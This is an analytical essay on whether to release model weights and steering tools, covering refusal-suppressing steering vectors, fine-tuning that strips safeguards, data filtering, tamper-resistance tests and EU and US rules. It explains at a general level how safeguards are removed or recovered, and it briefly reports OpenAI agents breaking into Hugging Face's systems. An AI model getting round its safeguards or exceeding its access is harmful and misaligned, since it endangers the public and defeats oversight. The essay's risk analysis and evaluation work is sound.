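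Withholding an SAE would also do more to hinder developers than to stop people from suppressing refusals. Someone who wants to suppress refusals already knows which behaviour to change, so they can compute a difference of means without an SAE. A developer trying to find the cause of a fault needs the SAE more.

Withholding an item is easier to justify when it took unusual effort to find. For example, finding a vector that suppresses refusals while leaving the model's other abilities almost intact might take weeks of searching and testing. Publishing the method and the measured side effects, but not the vector, would give other researchers most of what they need to check the finding and build defences, while anyone who wanted the vector would have to repeat the search.

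## The arguments for and against releasing model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can recreate most of what a publisher might hold back, including steering vectors and SAEs. The developer's earlier decision about whether to publish the weights therefore matters more. People disagree mainly about the most capable models, and about what developers should do while nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

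### The case for release

People who favour release usually rely on five claims:

1. Outside researchers need weights to inspect models and correct them.
2. Users who have the weights can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work.
3. Release spreads power that a few companies would otherwise hold.
4. When many people examine a model, they find more of its faults.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm that release adds.

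US policy has leaned this way under two presidents. NTIA, a technology policy agency in the Department of Commerce, reported that open weights make AI available to more small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals (NTIA, 2024). It considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for active support for open models. Its reasons included academic research, the needs of organisations with sensitive data, and the strategic aim that the open models the world builds on should be American. The plan left release decisions to developers.

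The claim about privacy and adaptation is the easiest to accept. Even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and worries about open ones, agrees with it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A hospital, for example, can keep patient data in-house, adapt the model to its own tasks and go on using the same version. The size of these benefits is much less certain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they inferred it from research on open science and open-source software.

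### Meta's argument about power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the argument about power in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He doubts that anyone can build a single superhuman AI that is good for everybody, because people want conflicting things. He would rather give the technology to everyone, so that people with opposing interests keep each other in check. He argues that if only one person had a superhuman AI lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, if only one person had a superhuman hacking tool, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to repair their systems.

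The comparison with lawyers works best where both sides have similar tasks. In computer security, an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while the defender has to find them all. In biology, a victim's AI can't counter a virus the way a lawyer counters an argument. Meta replies that police forces and armies will have more computing power than criminals, and in some cases more advanced models. That may be true, but they can have more advanced models only if somebody withholds the best ones from public release. On biology, Zuckerberg points out that malicious people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, though he also calls for humility because there are few precedents.

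Letting everyone use a model is also different from giving them its weights. Much of what Zuckerberg promises is a personal assistant that Meta would provide, with a free version for billions of people, which would spread the use of AI but leave Meta in control of it. If Meta published the weights, people with the means to run the model themselves could use it without Meta. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, warns in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that many people can't use an openly licensed system, because others hold the data, computers and skills it requires.

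Releasing a model's weights lets other companies host it and compete on price. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models differ in other ways, so openness may not fully explain the price gap. It seems that release takes power from the developer, but that much of it goes to hosting companies and skilled users.

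Meta's position has changed more than once. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Early in 2026 Meta declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer, and promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), an independent board will have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and to check whether each release meets them.

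Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta has a commercial motive for releasing weights, since its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's and openness sets it apart. That doesn't make the argument for openness wrong. But Meta refused to open one version of Muse Spark and promised to open another within months, so it is reasonable to ask how its view of the risks had changed.

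### Whether wide scrutiny makes models safer

Meta also cites the record of open-source software, where many people look for flaws, repair them and install the improved version. The comparison holds only in part, because a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights. Outside examiners therefore depend on the imperfect diagnostic methods described earlier. They still make discoveries, as Li and colleagues did when they tested how steering vectors affect refusals.

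Fixing flaws after release works less well for model weights than for software. Linux users install security updates because they want to be safe, but people who want a model's safeguards to fail will keep the old copy. Wide scrutiny therefore helps honest users get better models, but does less to prevent misuse of models already published.

Open models have helped defenders at least once. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. But a single incident doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers.

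### The case against release

The opposing case has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. Nobody can monitor what people do with downloaded weights.
3. Users can remove the safeguards.
4. Open models keep getting more capable.

If all four points are true, some developer will eventually publish a model that gives seriously dangerous help, and nobody will be able to stop people from using it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the points about recall, monitoring and safeguards. It also recognises that open weights help researchers and groups with little money.

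People who want restrictions differ in how far they would go. Özcan and colleagues would allow release when there is credible evidence that developers can control the risks. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". AISI describes the risk from highly capable open models as persistent and irreversible, but it doesn't call for a ban and wants to weigh the risk against the benefits.

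The difficulty is that critics object to the same properties that users value:

| Property of downloaded weights | Why a hospital might want it | Why critics object |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot withdraw them | Its software keeps working after the developer retires the model | The developer cannot take back a dangerous model |
| The developer cannot see how people use them | Patients' messages stay inside the hospital | The developer cannot notice someone planning a crime |
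| The user can change them | Its engineers can correct a fault in medical answers | A user can suppress refusals |

A rule that removed one of these properties would usually remove the benefit along with the risk. For example, a developer that could switch off every copy of a dangerous model could also switch off the hospital's copy.

Plenty of evidence already shows that users can remove safeguards, and the safeguards on recent open models hardly hindered AISI's hacking tests. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. They also doubt that licences help much, citing an allegation that people in China used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

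### What it means that release is permanent

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Publishing a dangerous model is therefore a harder mistake to correct than withholding a safe one, which the developer can still publish later.

As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model brings benefits worth 10 a month if the model is safe, and causes a total loss of 500 if it is dangerous. By waiting six months, the developer would find out which. Waiting costs 60 if the model is safe and saves 500 if it is dangerous. If $p$ is the probability that it is dangerous, waiting is the better choice when

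$$500p > 60(1-p),$$

which is true when $p$ is above about 11%. The developer doesn't have to think that the model is probably dangerous for waiting to make sense.

But the delay helps only if the developer learns something in those six months. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch what customers do with it and let outsiders test it. If it only waits, it takes the same risk six months later. Waiting also achieves less if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, because releasing the weights then adds less risk.

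### How much past safety proves

Summarising the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus that future models are highly likely to give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, for example in creating pathogens or automating cyberattacks. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety.

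That warning is slightly too strong. If recent open models had made catastrophes likely, some would probably have happened by now, so their absence is some evidence that those models did not. It is much weaker evidence about future models, which will be more capable. How soon open models gain a new ability depends on how far they lag behind the best closed ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

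Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January.

In its data, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so by this comparison Kimi was at least five months behind. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro came out in the same week as Kimi and scored 159.4, almost eight points more than Kimi. Each score is uncertain by several points, so comparing two models gives only a rough estimate of the lag.

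AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also contain no defenders who fight back.

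Epoch's researchers have since made their own estimate for hacking, using the newer GLM-5.3, which appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

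AISI concludes that the gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models from most of 2025. Epoch's later figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's estimate of the lag compares GLM-5.2 with models from before that jump, and AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make a similar one. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder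 reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Nobody can measure how many months open models are behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 until they catch up.

### Does the lag give defenders time?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can watch for misuse and block accounts, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before open models catch up.

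The lag before open models gain a new ability prevents more attacks if defenders use it to fix security holes. Suppose, for illustration, that the ability would lead to 100 successful attacks a month once open models have it. A five-month lag alone then prevents 500 attacks. If defenders also close 60% of the holes in that time, there are 40 attacks instead of 100 every month after that.

Whether defenders can do this depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users. Although the developers had found the flaws first, users were still exposed, because a public fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Papadatos made a similar point about institutions when he told The Next Web that a hospital can't change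 its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

A lag of several months probably helps a lot with software that updates itself quickly. It mostly postpones the harm to a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates. The same is true of fraud, which exploits people's trust and can't be patched by engineers, though the lag still gives banks and the police some time to adapt.

Unlike a single delay, a steady lag can also help defenders for as long as it lasts, provided that closed developers give defenders access to their models and keep attackers out. Programmers keep writing code with new flaws, so defenders never finish. But if closed models stay five months ahead, a defender who can use them always has a better tool than an attacker who has only open ones. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg suggests that leading developers commit engineers to securing critical infrastructure and share unfinished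 versions of new models with the government. Both proposals would make better use of the defenders' advantage.

However, open models lag behind closed ones largely because the developers of the strongest models keep their weights closed. If they all published their weights on the day of launch, defenders would have no head start. The argument that a strong model can be released because closed models are still ahead therefore depends on other developers not releasing theirs.

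### Whether researchers need public weights

Some safety research requires access to weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. This supports the claim that researchers need weights, but not that the public must have them. A company could let approved researchers run supervised experiments on the internals of a closed model while the weights stay on the company's servers. The National Deep Inference Fabric already runs outsiders' experiments on open models in this way, so the technology exists.

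How well this would work depends on the research:

| What the researcher wants to do | Would supervised access be enough? |
|---|---|
| Read activations and fit a probe | Yes, if the company runs the researcher's code |
| Steer the model and measure the side effects | Yes, if the company lets the researcher see harmful answers |
| Train a full set of SAEs | In principle, but the company would have to supply a lot of computing and storage |
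| Test whether fine-tuning removes the safeguards | Yes, on a separate copy that the company deletes afterwards |
| Repeat an experiment years later | Only if the company keeps the old model and still grants access |
| Correct a fault for the researcher's own use | Only if the company agrees to run the corrected version |

Most obstacles come from the company's control over the work, not the technology. A company that chooses its own examiners can favour friendly ones, and it may want to delay an embarrassing result. A public body such as AISI could choose the researchers instead, and a contract could guarantee their right to publish. But no selection process would admit everyone who might find something. For example, the work on language features at Universitas Indonesia needed no approval because the weights were public.

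The case for releasing weights also depends on which models researchers need. Most of the steering experiments described so far used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, which were much less capable than the strongest models of their time. If the results also hold for the strongest models, researchers can learn most of what they need without new frontier releases. If they don't, someone has to study the strongest models directly, but supervised access would be enough for most measurements.

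Some results seem to change with model size. Braun and colleagues found that steering damaged the text of larger models less, and that prompting controlled them better. This is a reason to give outsiders access to large models, but a weaker reason to publish the weights.

The research argument therefore strongly supports keeping a good range of open models available, but it is a fairly weak reason to release the weights of each new frontier model. The argument is stronger against a company that gives independent researchers no access to its closed models, because that company can't cite supervised access as an alternative to release.

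### Facts, values and the burden of proof

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, count how many flaws defenders repair in that time, and test whether findings from small models hold for large ones. They could also measure how much harm a release adds, though so far they have done this poorly.

Other disagreements are about values, and even perfect measurements would not settle them. Privacy and monitoring conflict, and people weigh them differently. Zuckerberg treats the concentration of power as a central danger of advanced AI. Someone could accept all his predictions and still care more about a small chance of mass deaths than about who controls the technology. Open models also raise a question of fairness, because the people who benefit from them have chosen to use them, while the victims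 of a fraud or cyberattack have not.

The sharpest disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is missing. In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, so it recommended leaving weights unrestricted and keeping the option to restrict future models. Özcan and colleagues also see large gaps in the evidence, but they want developers to keep capable models closed until there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. The two positions differ on whether critics must show that release is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe. The burden of proof could also increase with a model's capability, which is the idea behind tiered release.

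NTIA conceded that, under its approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous ability exist. If a closed model shows the ability first, a government can still act before an open model catches up. On current estimates for hacking, it would have about four to seven months to notice the danger, agree on a rule and bring it into force.

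## Tests, built-in protections and legal duties before weights are released

Developers can't take weights back after releasing them, so they have to find out beforehand what people could do with them. They can also try to build protections into the weights, and in some places the law now requires part of this work.

### Why a release test should assume that safeguards will fail

Developers often report how frequently a model refuses harmful requests. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests the released version, whereas a determined attacker will use a modified one.

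One test asked long questions about creating biological threats. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero only because it refused to answer, and an attacker can remove those refusals. After researchers trained away the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to attack their own models before release. An ordinary test gives a minimum for the harm a model can do, and a simulated attack gives a better estimate of the maximum. Tse and colleagues call this estimate an upper bound, which is too strong because a later attacker may find a better method. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, refusal tests are more misleading for those models.

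### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI considered an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but not build an equally good one from scratch. Wallace and colleagues then trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its general ability. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. OpenAI did not publish the retrained models.

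The team compared them with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

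The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Without hints, none of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks.

Before releasing the weights, OpenAI considered whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High. On most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

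The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training. But the estimate of the model's maximum ability may be too low, since the team used fairly small training sets and simple tools. The hacking results are a poor guide to current open models, which AISI found to be much more capable in 2026.

The study covered fine-tuning, extra tools and repeated attempts, but reports no test of steering. This omission probably makes little difference to the worst case, because the training had already removed nearly all refusals and steering adds no knowledge. A steering test would be more useful for estimating how much of the model's ability someone could reach with little money. Tse and colleagues list steering among the changes that a worst-case test should cover, along with fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights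 and merging models.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to make sure that removing a model's refusals exposes nothing dangerous. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To check the effect of this reduction, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without it. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology.

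O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more thoroughly and got a clearer result. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and one without. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for a list of technical terms connected with biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. This stage is cheap, and about 92% of the documents in the main training set passed it.
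2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each one contains dangerous material or only ordinary biology. Documents above a set threshold are left out.

The full process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skips the second stage and discards every document that fails the first. This removed 8.42% of the main training set, including a lot of harmless biology, but it lets through less of the dangerous material.

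O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of questions on subjects related to biological weapons to measure what the models had learned. The questions are harmless, but knowing the answers is a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare them.

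On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, in up to 10,000 training steps. The models substantially resisted this training throughout. The researchers report that attackers can consistently undo earlier protections within several hundred steps or fewer.

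This is a strong result against a casual attacker, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. An attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined could train for far longer and could presumably teach the model the subject eventually, though they would also need the missing text.

The models were small by current standards, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering also suits dangerous biology, which is specialised enough for a filter to find, better than scam emails, which require only ordinary writing and some knowledge of people. A developer could hardly remove both of those from the training data and still have a useful model.

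O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about biological threats to the training data, expecting them to protect the model further. They found no convincing benefit, and the documents often increased the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Why missing knowledge resists steering better than refusal

Suppressing a trained refusal can't expose information the model never learned. A steering vector is also too small to supply that information. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes, whereas the fine-tuning attacks used roughly a gigabyte of text.

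The test in *Deep Ignorance* that most resembles steering changed the models' activations in five layers. O'Brien and colleagues calculated the changes that would make a model answer a sample of questions correctly, then tried the same changes on other questions. This is a more powerful attack than a plain difference of means because the changes are calculated specifically to produce correct answers.

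The evidence that filtering resists steering is encouraging but mixed. The filtered models resisted this attack when the team scored each answer separately, but the attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but did not confirm, that the changes taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain why the attack worked on only one of the tests.

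Filtering training data fails when someone gives the model the missing material. Researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had read a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such material itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the material could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single short passage, but less so when the relevant facts are scattered across many technical papers, since a capable model could combine and explain them. As open models get better at reading, their lack of knowledge about the material will give less protection.

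### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods act after the main training, when the model has already learned the dangerous material. Circuit Breaking is meant to scramble what the model knows about a dangerous subject, by training it so that text on that subject produces activations perpendicular to the original ones. O'Brien and colleagues compared this method with filtering.

| What the attacker does | Trained refusal | Circuit Breaking | Data filtering |
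|---|---|---|---|
| Changes activations | Often fails | Partly resists | Partly resists |
| Trains the model on unrelated text | Can weaken | Fails quickly | Holds |
| Trains the model on the dangerous subject | Fails | Fails much sooner than filtering | Resists substantially |
| Puts the dangerous material in the prompt | Fails once the refusals are gone | Resists | Fails |

The two methods fail against different attacks, so it makes sense to combine them. Models with both did best overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both trained it on the dangerous subject and supplied the material in the prompt.

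A broader test gave less encouraging results for protections that developers add after the main training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and Tseng (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering that changed either the weights or the activations. They tried a range of settings for each attack on each model, because a defence can look strong if the attack is weak.

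The defences largely failed. The most damaging attack was usually a form of fine-tuning, so steering is probably not the hardest test for these defences. The result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' findings on filtering, because Hossain and colleagues tested defences that developers add later.

Unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a trained model, has similar problems. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the knowledge had only been hidden. The researchers recovered it by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing particular directions in activation space. The second method is closely related to steering, so a developer who relies on unlearning should test whether steering can recover the knowledge.

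### Three proposals for graded release

Under graded release, the public gets less access to a model as its estimated risk increases. Three recent publications discuss who should set the limits and what a developer should do when a model reaches them.

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes restricting a model when it exceeds a safety threshold for a specific threat, such as help with making a pathogen. Most models would stay open. AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with outside experts, and developers would apply them. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific benefits, verified researchers could download it, as they can download sensitive genetic data from some medical databases. Others could use it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would keep the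 model closed.

The main objection is that nobody has agreed on the thresholds, and developers could ignore them. In 2025 Anthropic took extra precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that, according to Özcan and colleagues, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. The two companies may have disagreed about the risk, or DeepSeek may not have tested for it. Either way, one company's caution doesn't limit what another releases. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that the most capable models may not fit any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

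A threshold for dangerous help also depends on who gets the help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many described attackers with undefined terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, had mostly published no such descriptions. Zhang proposes that developers describe possible attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time.

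One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has less than $1,000. This person already knows the subject, so a useful test would measure whether the model helps with planning. Another example is a criminal group of five that has more money but knows little about its targets, so a test should measure whether the model speeds up the group's research. Describing both as "moderately capable" would hide this difference.

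Zhang wants developers to write these profiles before they test a model, so that they can't choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. An independent body would compare the tests with the profiles whenever there was a new safety policy or a new frontier model. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. Zhang leaves acceptable risk and staged release to later work, so the proposal is only groundwork for graded release.

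The main difficulty, as Tse and colleagues point out, is that a release reaches every kind of attacker at once, and skilled attackers can supply the rest with altered versions of the model. A test based only on the lone graduate could therefore be falsely reassuring unless the developer assumes the graduate can download the best altered version a skilled team could make.

Tse and colleagues present the most detailed scheme. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the company that makes the GLM models. It sorts models into three zones:

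| Zone | What puts a model there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit set in advance for a particular danger | Suspends the release |

A developer sets the limits by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a few years, if hospitals have better security by then. Tse and colleagues also want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't monitor what happens after release.

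The main weakness is that the developer makes the decision, using an overall judgement of the four considerations with no fixed numbers. A company that wants to release its model could easily persuade itself that society is resilient enough. An outside audit would make this harder, and the scheme recommends the most intensive testing, including such audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

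Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI first gave the model to selected security partners, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders some time. But Epoch AI used this model for its Firefox attacks, so a staged release can still give the public a capable hacking tool.

### The EU's exemption for open models

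The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025 it has required companies that put new ones on the European market to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to businesses that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Article 53 exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer doesn't have to publish all the training data and code, though the Open Source Initiative's definition comes closer to requiring this. A model whose licence forbids certain uses may not qualify, even if anyone can download the weights.

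The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Even if they publish the weights, developers of these models must test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking.

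Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the Code puts more weight on safeguards and documentation beforehand. The Act doesn't prohibit the release of weights above the threshold. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights this could only stop official downloads, not retrieve copies already downloaded.

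### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States has no federal law that sets safety conditions for publishing a model's weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced models to report safety information, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found only voluntary federal guidelines that year, and the AI Action Plan then left release decisions to developers.

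Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish a report when they release a new model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Any of these developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The law has no general exemption for open weights, but it doesn't forbid developers to publish them.

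California's threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations would face the EU's full duties for systemic risk but fall outside the California law. Small developers' models and many open models fall below both thresholds, so neither set of duties applies to them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety policies. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required developers to be transparent about the risks of weapons and hacking, without specifying which technical safeguards to use. These laws could require a developer to publish a worst-case test it has done, but they don't specify how to do one.

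The federal government also opposes the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### Whether the rules cover a steering library

None of these duties for model developers applies to a steering library as such. EasySteer, for example, contains code and a few small vectors, and it can't generate text until someone loads a model. It isn't a general-purpose model under the EU Act, and it doesn't meet the threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations. SAE sets of any size probably fall outside the rules too, because they only analyse another model's activations.

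The EU Act mentions tools in its stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants. Once those rules apply, suppliers of tools used in such a system will have to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs. Article 25 exempts people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is itself a general-purpose model. A steering library under Apache 2.0 should therefore be exempt, but a company that uses it in a recruitment system would still be responsible for how the system behaves.

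In the EU, someone who changes a model can take on a developer's legal duties, but steering is unlikely to trigger them. According to Tse and colleagues, a person becomes responsible as a provider after significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a change that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

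Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and took $10^{25}$ operations to train. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Making a steering vector from 100 texts of 500 tokens each would then take

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 50{,}000 = 10^{16}$$

operations. A third of the original training is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, more than 300 million times as much. A vector that suppressed the model's refusals could greatly increase the risk and still be far below this guide.

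The amount of computing used to change a model is a reasonable guide to whether the change added new abilities, but a poor guide to whether it weakened the model's safeguards. Legislators could instead judge a change by how much it increases harmful answers. This would cover both fine-tuning and steering vectors folded into the weights, but somebody would have to test each altered model, and the rule would be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders.

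A rule for the libraries themselves would be harder to write. If it covered any software that changes a model's activations, it would include the tools developers use to correct stray Chinese words and sycophancy. A narrower rule could cover vectors and altered models that their publishers describe as ways to remove safeguards. Publishers could avoid it by changing the description, although a hosting site could still test the files.
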